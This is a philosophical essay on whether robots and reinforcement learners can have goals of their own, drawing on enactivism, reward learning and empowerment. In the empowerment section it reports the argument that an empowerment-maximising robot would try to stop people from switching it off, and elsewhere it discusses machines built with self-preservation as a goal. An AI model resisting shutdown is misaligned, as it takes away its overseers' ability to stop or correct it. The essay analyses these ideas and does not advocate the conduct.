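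Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select robots that could approach a long series of lights while keeping their neurons within bounds. The robots had normal vision throughout evolution, and he swapped their left and right sensors only afterwards. They could no longer find the lights, and in most cases this sent neurons out of bounds, so the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots began approaching lights again. They also eventually adapted when he drastically changed the strength of their sensors or motors.

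The recovery is surprising because the rule does not involve light. Di Paolo and Iizuka attribute it to a link that evolution had established between the robot's behaviour and its internal stability. A neuron's activity depends on what the sensors detect, which depends on how the robot moves. In these robots, the disruption to steering also destabilised the neurons, and the changes that made the neurons stable again restored the steering. But this link was particular to the robots that evolution happened to produce, and a different network might have become stable while its robot drove in circles.

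If a swap ruins a robot's steering but leaves its neurons within bounds, the rewiring doesn't start, and the robot can keep driving away from every light it meets.

Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, returned to the experiment in 2010 with a robot that had only three neurons. The activity yᵢ of each neuron changes according to

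τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢzⱼ + Σₖ sₖᵢIₖ

Here τᵢ determines how slowly neuron i responds, zⱼ is the output of neuron j, and wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. Iₖ is the reading of light sensor k, and sₖᵢ is how strongly that sensor affects neuron i. The first term makes activity fade without input, and the other two add the influence of the neurons and the sensors.

Each sensor's reading is one divided by the square root of its distance from the light. If the light is 25 units from the left sensor and 27 from the right, the readings are 0.200 and 0.192. After a swap, the network receives 0.192 on the left and 0.200 on the right, as if the light were on the other side.

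Evolution could choose among four rules for changing each connection, one of which was to leave it alone. Another was

Δwⱼᵢ = δ ηⱼᵢ pᵢ zⱼzᵢ

The factor pᵢ is zero while the neuron's activity, corrected for a fixed bias, lies between −2 and 2, so the whole product is zero and the connection does not change. Outside that range, the connection changes in proportion to the outputs of the two neurons it joins, and δ keeps its strength between −8 and 8. Evolution has tuned the rules and the rates ηⱼᵢ in advance, so the rewiring is not a blind search.

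Santos and colleagues swapped the sensors every 250 seconds over a lifetime of 15,000 seconds, so each robot had 30 periods of normal vision and 30 of inverted vision. Half of its score in each period depended on approaching the light and half on keeping its neurons within bounds. With normal vision, a robot had to do well throughout its life. With inverted vision, it received credit for doing badly in the first half of its life and well in the second. Evolution therefore selected for both the initial breakdown and the recovery, whereas in Di Paolo's experiment it had selected for neither.

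After the first swap, the best robot kept turning in circles and hardly approached the light until its sensors were swapped back. Over 10,000 test runs, its performance with inverted vision started near zero and rose steadily during about the first 10,000 seconds of life, which included 20 inverted periods. Its stability improved mostly in the second half of those 10,000 seconds. Steering could improve sooner because it benefited as soon as the neurons' activity moved toward the bounds, whereas the stability score rose only when the activity got inside them.

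By the end, the robot could find lights with either arrangement and no longer needed to go out of bounds to switch between them. The neural activity behind its normal vision had also changed, although its behavior still looked the same.

### Are the bounds the robot's norms?

As well as correcting errors, these robots change how they deal with the world when their old way fails, so they plausibly modulate their interactions. They have a better claim than the thermostat to interactional asymmetry, the enactivist condition about who is doing something to whom.

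Santos and colleagues, however, chose the bounds themselves. If the activity of a simulated neuron rises from 2 to 3, nothing overheats or breaks. The only consequence is that some connections start to change, because a researcher wrote that rule. Setting the limits at −3 and 3 would have produced a different robot, but not one that was any safer at an activity of 2.5. By contrast, too little oxygen harms a person no matter where anyone sets the limit.

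Real neurons also regulate themselves. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and her colleagues reported that neurons adjust the strength of their inputs, which keeps their firing rates within limits. This encouraged Ashby's followers. The simulated neurons copy this regulation, but they don't face the danger that living neurons do. A living neuron can die if it fires too much for too long, and it belongs to an animal that needs it.

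The lights also did nothing for the robots, since they were not food. Di Paolo wanted the robots to approach them, so he evolved the robots by breeding from the ones that did. The first robots arguably found their own way to recover, because nobody had selected them for recovering. That is a reason to credit them with the solution, but approaching the lights was still Di Paolo's goal rather than their own.

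A robot could choose among goals without those goals being its own, and Di Paolo and Iizuka built a simulated agent to show this. The agent moves left and right beneath falling shapes. When an outside signal is 0, it catches circles and avoids diamonds, and when the signal is 1, it does the opposite. The best versions succeeded more than 85% of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then added a small oscillating circuit that set the signal from inside the agent, based partly on the circuit's own rhythm and partly on when and where a shape came into view. The agent now caught some circles and avoided others, and an onlooker might have called it capricious.

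But the circuit would have worked just as well from another room, sending its signal by remote control. Di Paolo and Iizuka object that such a design merely replaces the human controller with a module that controls the rest of the system. They conclude that autonomy depends on how the whole system is organised, so an engineer cannot add it as a function.

Di Paolo and Iizuka's alternative is a robot with two kinds of light to choose from and two safe ranges for each neuron. Artificial evolution selects robots whose neurons stay in the first range while they approach light A and in the second while they approach light B. When neurons leave both ranges, their connections change. A robot that has settled into one range tends to keep approaching the same light and ignore the other, until a disturbance pushes its neurons out and they settle in the second range. The robot has something like a preference,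 but no part of it contains the preference or directs the robot's behaviour. This seems an improvement on the oscillating circuit. However, the designers fixed both ranges and decided what each was for, and Di Paolo and Iizuka do not claim that either agent is autonomous in their strong sense.

Goals may not emerge simply because designers interfere less. Di Paolo and Iizuka discuss an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2002), who tried to evolve a robot that would learn whether a light marked the location of a goal. The light was next to the goal in half the cases and far away in the other half. When the researchers rewarded only reaching the goal, the robots evolved to always do the same thing, such as moving left, and were right half the time. Since the light was on average no guide to the goal, robots that responded to it had no advantage. Learning evolved only after the researchers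 added a reward for approaching the light, which they could then remove. Di Paolo and Iizuka call it an apparent paradox that designers may need to think harder about how to start the process if they want a system to build more of itself.

### A habit that keeps itself going

The bounds would more plausibly be the robot's own if crossing them threatened something that the robot's activity sustained, perhaps a habit. In 2014, Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran published a model of habits in which a simulated robot's past behaviour shapes what it does next.

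They called its controller an *iterant deformable sensorimotor medium*. It can be pictured as a map on which each point stands for a combination of sensor readings and motor settings. As the robot moves, it traces a path across the map and leaves records of the direction its state was changing. If it later comes near a recorded point, the record pushes the motors to change in that direction again. Records grow stronger when the robot passes near them and fade when it does not.

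A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a pattern can persist or disappear. Suppose a robot has fallen into circling a pillar. Each record on its path loses 1 unit of strength per second and gains 5 units each time the robot passes. If a lap takes four seconds, every record gains 5 units and loses 4 per lap, so the habit grows stronger. If someone puts a box in the way and the lap takes six seconds, every record loses 6 units per lap but still gains only 5, so the habit weakens. A record with a strength of 30 will be gone after 30 laps, or three minutes, unless the robot finds a shorter way round.

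The designers wrote the rules by which records strengthen and fade, but the pattern of circling the pillar came from the robot's history. Its standard for success also differs from that of the light-seeking robots. The pattern succeeds as long as it brings about its own repetition, even if circling is of no use to anyone, and fails if it changes the robot's behaviour in a way that lets the records fade.

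Such a pattern arguably meets all three enactivist conditions, including the one about norms. Each record lasts only because the robot returns to it, and the robot returns because the other records guide it there. The records form a network whose parts depend on one another and would fade in isolation, which gives the pattern some individuality. The pattern modulates the robot's interactions with its surroundings through the motors. It can also adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help it last, so its own persistence can serve as the norm for that modulation.

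It is less clear whether the pattern adapts *because* it is in danger. It comes closer than a bacterium that swims regardless of its metabolism, because the strength of the records affects how strongly they steer the robot. But in the simple case, a fading record only steers the robot less, so the pattern lacks adaptivity for the same reason a candle flame does. A pattern that recovers only because the robot happens to drift back onto its old path is robust, but it has not regulated anything.

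### From one habit to many

Barandiaran himself does not think a single habit is enough. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, he and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, where flowing water deepens the channel and so draws more water into it. A habit likewise strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it, and sometimes reshapes its surroundings. But they write that a lone habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". The parasite comparison is apt, since a habit like nail-biting can be very good at perpetuating itself while doing nothing for the person who has it.

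Barandiaran and Rama think that norms belonging to a subject appear when many habits depend on one another. They call the units of behaviour *sensorimotor schemes*, which are reliable ways of coordinating movement and perception, such as reaching for something or grasping it. In the body, the liver and lungs can keep working only if the heart pumps at a suitable rate, so the rest of the body *presupposes* that it will. This gives the heart a standard to meet that, unlike Millikan's, does not depend on its evolutionary history. Barandiaran and Rama argue that schemes presuppose one another in a similar way. A grasp presupposes a reach that brought the hand to the right place, and many larger activities presuppose the ability to do both. Each use of a scheme can help or harm the viability of the whole network.

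A goal, on this account, is a temporary stable state that constrains the schemes below it and belongs to a larger web of goals. Behaviour is directed at a goal only if three things are true:

- The system starts an action that one can identify in relation to the goal.
- While acting, it compensates for disturbances or tries another strategy.
- It ends in an appropriate way, by recognising success and moving on, by persisting because it has not yet succeeded, or by giving up coherently.

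The third requirement is the most interesting one for robots. Di Paolo and Iizuka noticed that evolved robots tend to stay near their targets. A person who has hammered in a nail puts the hammer down, and may then be open for a while to whatever comes up. A robot that keeps approaching a light after reaching it could meet the first two requirements and still fail the third.

Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to the A-not-B error, a mistake that infants make. An infant finds a toy several times at place A, watches someone hide it at place B, and still reaches for A. The reach may be smooth, but in their view it is an error because the infant's goals and schemes lack coordination, and calling it an error doesn't require appealing to a designer or natural selection. The same explanation could apply to a robot's mistakes if the robot had a rich enough web of habits.

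The web of habits gives a better answer to the question of who benefits than the circling robot did, because one habit can now harm the others, but the answer may still be incomplete. An infant's schemes belong to a body that has to eat, and Barandiaran and Rama describe the sensorimotor network as supported by the living organism and contributing to it. A person who emigrates may lose many habits at once and find that distressing, but she still exists and can form new ones. If a robot lost its entire web of habits, the machine would remain, but there might be nobody for whom the loss was bad.

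### Giving robots vulnerable bodies

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observed that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They proposed machines that regulate their own bodies as living things do, with self-preservation as an overarching goal. Soft materials with sensors throughout would let such a machine register strain and damage. Man and Damasio hoped it might then have some equivalent of feeling and a reason to care about what it did.

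A soft robot that withdraws when something pierces it would have more at stake than the robots with bounded neurons, since its essential variable would track real damage. But being easy to damage doesn't make something precarious. A vase breaks easily, but it doesn't have to do anything to remain a vase. If an engineer gives a soft robot the goal of avoiding punctures, that goal may still be derived from the engineer, who could reverse it so that the robot moved toward sharp objects just as persistently until it fell apart.

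A robot that must find a charger has a need that it can fail to meet, but Froese and Ziemke would answer that this doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with an empty battery is still the same system and someone can recharge it. The need would be more like a bacterium's if the robot used its energy to renew its parts, so that without power it gradually stopped being a robot.

Matthew Sims moved closer to this in 2022 with *self-concern*, a complex system's tendency to bring about states that let it keep maintaining itself. He argued that the tasks researchers use to judge AI mean nothing to the AI, whereas every organism has the task of staying viable. In his view, engineers should try to reproduce the organisation behind self-concern and not just its effects on behaviour. This is the right target by enactivist standards, but it brings back the hard problem of building something that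 maintains itself.

A vulnerable robot would also be awkward to own, because people normally want a machine that survives a flat battery and that they can repair. Ordinary robots therefore lack precariousness partly because engineers have good reasons to avoid it, not only because the technology is immature.

### The free energy principle

Some researchers hope to describe self-maintenance mathematically with the *free energy principle*. The neuroscientist Karl Friston first developed it as a theory of the brain and later extended it to living systems in general. Roughly, it treats a thing that persists as if it had a model of its surroundings and acted to avoid sensations that are improbable under that model. For example, a fish that stays alive is usually in water, so the sensations of being in water are highly probable under a model of its life. A fish that acts to bring about probable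 sensations will therefore tend to stay in water.

The surprise of a sensation s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the model gives it. A system cannot usually calculate this directly, but it can reduce a quantity F that is never smaller:

F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the system's current guess about the causes of its sensations is from the best guess its model allows. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The system can lower F by improving its guess or by acting in ways that make its sensations less surprising.

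A robot whose model gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold a probability of 0.1 will move toward warmth, because if its guesses are perfect, F is about 0.11 when it is warm and 2.30 when it is cold. If an engineer swaps the two probabilities, the same robot will move toward cold. So we can't tell from the equation alone whose norm the robot is following. The probabilities may describe what the robot needs in order to persist, or they may just be settings an engineer chose.

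Enactivists disagree about how serious this is. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) defends using the free energy principle to model sensorimotor autonomy in artificial agents, meaning stable patterns of interaction that sustain themselves and can ground values, norms and goals. Enactivism supplies the account of why things matter to an agent, and the principle supplies mathematics that enactivism lacks.

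Critics reply that the mathematics leaves out what makes an agent autonomous. They say it describes a system as tending to return to a fixed set of characteristic states, whereas organisms develop, as a caterpillar does into a butterfly, and their history can change which states are normal for them. Defenders answer that this misreads the principle, which does not require organisms to be stationary. Critics also question whether the formalism accounts for interactional asymmetry, in which the system, rather than its environment, regulates the exchange between them. The formalism treats influence as running both ways across a statistical boundary, and it is unclear where the system's regulation fits in.

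Kiverstein and colleagues seem right that a formalism can be useful without settling these questions. A modeller can also make the asymmetry in Barandiaran's own equations disappear by changing which quantities count as parameters. But the defenders need the enactivist half of their proposal, because if minimising free energy were enough for having purposes, the robot would have acquired a new purpose of its own when the engineer exchanged two probabilities.

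### Does a simulated pattern maintain anything?

Most of the systems in this section exist only in computers. Di Paolo and Iizuka warn against confusing a *model* of a phenomenon with an *instantiation*, which is a real case of it. For example, a simulated cell could help a biologist understand metabolism, but it does not consume any sugar. A model can leave out nearly everything about its subject and still help explain it, and it can even be useful because it fails. Di Paolo and Iizuka say explicitly that their own robots are models.

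On the negative view, a simulated habit doesn't maintain anything either. Its records are numbers in a computer's memory, and the hardware and power supply keep them there whether or not the robot circles its pillar. The records fade because a line of code subtracts from them. If the programmer deletes that line, the habit will last even if the robot never repeats it. The habit is therefore precarious only because someone programmed it to be, whereas a bacterium has no equivalent line to delete.

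A simulated habit's existence is at risk if the pattern has to keep itself going while the simulation runs. Another common argument, that the habit was never at risk because one can pause the simulation for a year and resume it unchanged, is therefore weaker. Laboratories routinely freeze bacteria and revive them later, and nobody concludes that the bacteria never needed food because they don't need it while frozen.

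The positive answer starts from Varela's definition of autonomy, which did not specify any material. In the simulation, a record's later strength depends on what the robot does, which depends in turn on the other records. These are causal relations among states of a physical computer, not just a way of describing it. Froese and Ziemke also require only that a system generate its identity "at some level of description", which might include a level at which the parts are records and movements. Di Paolo and Iizuka allow that people might one day create artificial autonomy without building an artificial cell.

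This answer is more persuasive if the same controller runs a physical robot. The robot's habit is then a pattern in how real wheels move around a real pillar, and the box in the way is a real obstacle. A person's habit of walking home by a certain street is also a pattern of movement, and repetition sustains it by changing her brain. It would be strange to say that she has a habit but the robot only simulates one.

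But a system can have a real habit without having a purpose of its own. The argument from the deleted line still applies to the physical robot, since the programmer can make its habit permanent without repairing or feeding anything. The two answers may therefore both be partly right. The habit does sustain itself under the rules in force, but the designer supplied those rules, including the one that puts the habit at risk.

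This suggests using separate terms for three achievements. *Agentic functionality* is the ability to do what we expect of an agent, such as reaching a target and recovering from a disruption. *Agency-like organisation* is an arrangement of parts that resembles the one enactivists find in agents, such as a pattern whose elements sustain one another. *Genuine agency* also requires that the system really has something at stake in what it does.

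Di Paolo's light-seeking robots have agentic functionality, and the link between their inner stability and their behaviour gives them a little of the organisation. The habit model has more of the organisation, although its robot may be worse at anything an engineer would want it to do. A more capable robot is therefore not necessarily closer to having purposes of its own.

Neither system is a clear case of genuine agency by enactivist standards. A physical robot with many interdependent habits and a body that it had to renew would be a much better candidate. Its designer might still have built it to find lights, and if finding them didn't help keep the robot going, that purpose would still be derived from the designer. But if the robot neglected the lights to repair itself, it would be succeeding by its own standard even though it was failing by the designer's.

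## A system trained by reward: a standard of success supplied from outside

The light-seeking robots rewired themselves when their neurons left a safe range. In *reinforcement learning*, a program instead changes its behavior according to a number, called the *reward*, that it receives after each choice. A program that can pull one of two levers is a simple example.

The program keeps an estimate, Q, of how much each lever pays. Both estimates start at 0. After pulling a lever and receiving a reward r, the program updates its estimate for that lever:

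Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The difference r − Q is the error in the estimate, and α is the fraction of the error the program corrects. If α is 0.5 and the left lever always gives a reward of 1, the left estimate rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875.

Suppose the program starts with the left lever and then pulls whichever lever has the higher estimate, except on every fourth turn, when it tries the other one. After four turns, someone moves the reward from the left lever to the right.

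| Go | Lever | Reward | Left estimate | Right estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Left | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Left | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 | Right | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 5 | Left | 0 | 0.438 | 0 |
| 6 | Left | 0 | 0.219 | 0 |
| 7 | Left | 0 | 0.109 | 0 |
| 8 | Right | 1 | 0.109 | 0.5 |
| 9 | Right | 1 | 0.109 | 0.75 |
| 10 | Right | 1 | 0.109 | 0.875 |

Unrewarded pulls of the left lever would never be enough to make the program switch. Each one halves the estimate for the left lever, but that estimate stays above 0, and the estimate for the right lever is 0 until the program happens to try it again on the eighth turn.

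The program passes the causal test that the thermostat failed, because it changes its policy when its actions have different effects. But its continued existence never depended on reward. It received no reward from the fifth try to the seventh, and it still had the same memory, power supply and two levers. If both levers permanently stopped giving rewards, its estimates would fall toward 0 and it would keep pulling them.

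### What the reward is for

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the standard textbook on the method. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the reward as the designer's way of communicating to the agent "what you want achieved". A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one that was also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Sutton and Barto treat the calculation of the reward as external to the agent, even if it happens inside a robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

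One of their examples is a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out while it is searching and someone has to rescue it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search on a low battery finds two cans nine times out of ten and drains the battery the tenth time, while waiting for people to bring cans yields one. Counting only the next reward, searching is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 and waiting is worth 1, so the robot does better to search. If the designer changes the penalty to −30, searching is worth −1.2 and the robot does better to wait. The battery hasn't changed, but the designer has changed how bad running flat is as far as the robot's learning is concerned.

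Sutton and Barto also state a *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected total reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this among the dogmas that have shaped the field. Even if the hypothesis is true, it means only that a reward can represent any goal, whether a kitten's need for warmth or a customer's wish for clean floors.

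### Butlin's conditions for agency

Computer scientists routinely call reinforcement learners "agents". The philosopher Patrick Butlin defends this usage in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), arguing that such systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. The conditions appear in an earlier paper, *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022), which starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action.

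Dretske held that a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state, partly because that state is correlated with something in its surroundings. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system registers one. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also meets this description, though it performs a function, as a heart does, without pursuing a goal. In training, AlexNet assigns probabilities to the categories, receives the correct label and adjusts its connections. A pattern of activity correlated with pandas comes to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation.

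Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs, and a process that includes learning has made them do so.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how inputs and outputs lead to further inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction.

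AlexNet fails the second condition because labelling one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training method would not register such an effect anyway. A reinforcement learner in a changing environment can learn to do something now because of what it will be able to do afterwards. One common method replaces the error r − Q with

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

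Suppose a program has to enter a room, which brings no reward, before it can pull a lever that brings a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, let the program correct half of each error, and start both estimates at 0. On the first visit, the estimate for entering the room stays at 0 and the estimate for pulling the lever rises to 0.5. On the second visit, entering the room leads to a situation with an estimated value of 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the estimate for entering rises to 0.225. With enough visits it approaches 0.9. The program will then enter the room even if staying outside brings a reward of 0.2 and ends the episode, because the estimate for entering now reflects the reward that comes later.

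Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level from the pixels on the screen and the score. His conditions sort it and several other systems as follows:

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Its outputs do not affect its later inputs |
| A planner that works from a model its programmer supplied | No | It does not learn |
| A language model trained only to predict the next word | No | Its predictions in training do not affect the text it gets next |
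| A copy of a game-player, trained on that player's moves | No | Its training takes no account of what the moves lead to |
| The two-lever program | No | Pulling a lever does not change the situation it faces next |
| DQN | Yes | It learns moves for the sake of later scores |
| DQN after its training has stopped | Yes | Its moves still result from that learning |

The two-lever program is a multi-armed bandit learner, and Butlin says that such systems are not generally agents. The program passes the causal test, since it pulls the right lever because of what pulling it has brought about. It fails Butlin's test because he wants to capture the ability to do one thing for the sake of another, which the program never has to do. His verdict may seem harsh, since a gambler who moves to a better slot machine is acting, even though her play doesn't affect the machines. But unlike the program, she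 also walked to the casino in order to gamble.

Butlin's view of the copied game-player is harder to accept. Even if it made exactly the same moves as DQN in every situation, he would deny that it acts, because its training depended on matching the right answers, not on the consequences of its moves. He accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance, would not be an agent at first either. Yet if the replica jumped out of the way of a falling tree, most people would say that it had acted.

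One could avoid this result by basing agency on what happens inside a system when it acts, such as whether it reasons about its options. Butlin replies that such an account would have trouble separating DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. Some philosophers might accept that consequence. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. DQN estimates how good each move is but has no separate model of what each move would lead to, so it seems to fail this test. A system called R-Max would pass, because it learns tables of what follows each action and searches several steps ahead. Butlin thinks systems like R-Max can do something that one may reasonably call acting for reasons, but he treats this as a richer form of agency than the minimum.

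Butlin also argues that learning gives a system goals. As in Millikan's account of functions, the features that feedback preserves have the function of doing what got them preserved. In a reinforcement learner, whole sequences of outputs also occur because of their contribution to later reward, so the goal belongs to the whole system and not to one of its parts. DQN is therefore subject to a norm by which a move that throws away points is bad.

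That is a good reason to say that DQN has a goal, but it does not make the goal DQN's own in the enactivist sense. Butlin explicitly sets aside biological accounts of agency such as Barandiaran's, and notes that learning processes themselves come from natural selection or designers. If Atari's programmers had awarded points for crashing the spaceship, the same process would have given DQN that goal instead.

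### Evaluating oneself by someone else's standard

When a system learns from reward, its designer supplies the reward, and the system's survival does not depend on it. Enactivists object to this because they look for a system's own norms in the way it maintains itself.

Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook, now concedes much of the point. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026), Rafiee and Sutton distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success come from the system itself. Discussions of machine goals often confuse the two. In their view, supervised learning provides neither self-evaluation nor internal criteria, because people supply the correct answers. A control system, such as a thermostat, continuously measures how far it is from its target, but it evaluates only the present moment, and somebody else set the target.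 A reinforcement learner can evaluate a whole course of behaviour by its effects, including delayed ones, but its criteria are still external because they come from the reward function.

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin points out that when a simple network is being trained, the reward determines how its connections change after it has produced an output. The network does not take in the reward as it takes in a picture, and the reward does not affect how it processed the input that led to that output. Only the learned estimate deserves to be called self-evaluation. The two-lever program compares 0.109 with 0.5 and pulls the right lever as a result.

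A defender of artificial agency can reply that nobody writes their own reward function. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, notes that it has to be in place beforehand, whether a designer or biology puts it there. A rat, for example, did not decide to like sugar, so if an outside origin disqualifies the program's standard, it seems to disqualify the rat's too.

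The reply shows that origin cannot be the difference that matters between the rat and the program, but there is another. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, so a rat that drank nothing but saccharin water could be rewarded at every sip and still starve. Its reward would have misled it, because sweetness normally indicates food and the rat needs food. Now suppose that a technician connects the program's reward to the wrong lever. The program learns to pull that lever, but it has not been misled about anything it needs. The rat's reward can be wrong by the standard of what the rat needs, whereas the program's reward can be wrong only by the standard of what the technician wanted.

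### Empowerment

If the problem is that designers choose the reward, one remedy is to give a machine *intrinsic motivation*, a motive that doesn't refer to any particular task. In one version, a program rewards itself for improving its predictions, which gives it a kind of curiosity. Rafiee and Sutton think such methods move toward a standard centred on the agent but fall short of full autonomy, in which norms would arise from the agent's own organisation.

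*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the most ambitious proposal of this kind for the enactivist's purposes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because they like to keep their options open. Empowerment measures how many such options an agent has, counting only those whose effects it can perceive. Formally, it is the most information that the agent's actions could carry to its later sensor readings:

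E(s) = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

A is the action the agent takes in state s, and S′ is what it senses afterwards. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that reading, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Their difference, I(A; S′), is the information the action carries about the reading. The maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions.

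*Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains that when each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment can be calculated by counting the different outcomes. For example, suppose a robot on a grid can step north, south, east or west or stay put, and can sense its position. In the middle of a room, its five actions lead to five positions, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Beside a wall, one step is blocked and four positions remain, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, three remain, which gives about 1.58 bits. If the robot is walled in on all sides, every action has the same result and its empowerment is zero. Its empowerment is also zero in the open if the position sensor breaks, because it can no longer detect the effects of its actions.

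Chance reduces the number. The mouse on the icy squares reached the side it chose three times out of four, so its choice between left and right carries only about 0.19 bits. If it slipped half the time, its choice would carry none. The location of the cheese doesn't affect either figure.

The formula scores a state but does not specify how to act in it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which uses empowerment to measure how much power people have, makes the same distinction. A program in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) turns the score into behaviour by calculating the empowerment of each state it could reach next and moving to the one with the most, breaking ties at random. Under this rule, the robot in the corner would move along the wall and then out into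 the room, even though nobody gave it the middle of the room as a goal.

Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have produced organisms that behave as if maximising empowerment when they have no more specific goal, though they say the evidence is not yet conclusive. They also equate zero empowerment with death, which would give any empowerment-seeking agent a reason to stay alive.

### Does empowerment make a machine's norms its own?

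In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment could satisfy Froese and Ziemke's two principles of enactive AI. The first principle is that a system must generate its own identity. Guckelsberger and Salge claim that an agent must be able to affect and sense its surroundings to meet its material and energy needs. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero therefore preserves its ability to keep meeting those needs, and they regard this circular process as a form of self-production.

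They compare empowerment with a battery reading. When someone switches off a robot, its battery can still be full, but its empowerment falls to zero because it can do nothing to regain control. So a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

The second principle requires a system to regulate its behaviour in relation to a limit on its viability. Guckelsberger and Salge imagine an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. It is unharmed both in the middle and at the edge, but at the edge it is more likely to end up where it can do nothing. Because empowerment depends on what the agent could do in the future, it can reflect the danger before any damage occurs. They also cite a simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani in which empowerment-maximising agents survived serious shortages of energy without anyone defining death for them.

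They conclude that empowerment satisfies both requirements, and that the value it assigns to things could amount to genuine concern. But they acknowledge that this conclusion depends on the agent's existence being precarious for some other reason, because maximising empowerment can help an agent cope with precariousness but does not by itself create it. They also assume that the system already has a boundary, and say it is unclear whether an empowerment-maximising agent would maintain one.

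Given that condition, it is doubtful how much empowerment helps make the norm the agent's own. A thermostat can switch the heater on or off and later sense the difference, so in a working house it has some empowerment for years without producing or repairing any of its parts. Guckelsberger and Salge could answer that the thermostat does nothing to *keep* its empowerment above zero. That is true, but then whether the norm is the agent's own depends mainly on whether the system has to work to stay in existence, which enactivists already required before anyone mentioned empowerment.

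Maximising empowerment doesn't depend on any particular task, but it still depends on the designer, who chooses that goal and decides which actions and sensors to count and how far ahead the robot looks. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the formula, the robot will seek out corners as reliably as it used to avoid them. Neither setting is better for an ordinary robot with a durable body, but the minus sign would probably be fatal to a robot that had to gather materials to renew itself.

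### Using a norm and depending on it

One could still hold that a norm becomes a system's own when the system uses it to correct itself. A violin pupil learns from her teacher what it is to play in tune, but eventually she hears and corrects her own wrong notes when she is alone. It would then be odd to insist that the standard is still only the teacher's, even though the pupil's survival does not depend on it.

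The pupil shows that a person can make someone else's norm her own, and that things other than survival can depend on meeting it. Her intonation affects whether she enjoys the piece, whether she can play with others and whether the hours of practice were worth it, and she may give up the violin if it stops mattering to her. The two-lever program also corrects itself, but it has no other concern that its success could help or harm. When someone moves the reward, the program adopts the new standard as readily as the old one.

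Even in that program, the preference for the left lever depended on the reward, and it disappeared when the lever stopped giving any. Rafiee and Sutton list learned competence among the things an artificial agent might maintain, along with battery charge and intact hardware. The learned preference may therefore be what the program stands to lose, like the habit of the robot that circled its pillar. But the robot's circling renewed the records that sustained it, whereas the program's preference did nothing to make the left lever give reward. When the preference faded, the program got just as much reward from the right lever.

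Making a system's existence depend on its reward would not be enough either. An engineer could add a rule that deletes the two-lever program if it goes ten turns without a reward. Failing would then get the program deleted, but only because of the rule, and she could just as easily write one that deletes it for succeeding. The reward would do nothing to hold the program together in either case.

The way the system works has to connect its success to its survival. Suppose a robot wears out as it moves, uses the materials it collects to replace its parts, and learns from a reward based on a sensor that measures wear. If the sensor jams and shows no wear, the robot will learn to neglect its repairs while its reward stays high. It will be making a mistake, as the rat does with the saccharin, even if an engineer chose the reward and no longer cares what happens to the robot.

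## A person with a notebook: agency extended into tools

The self-repairing robot could make a mistake only because it had needs. An artefact without needs might instead become part of someone who has them. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that even an ordinary notebook can become part of a person in this way.

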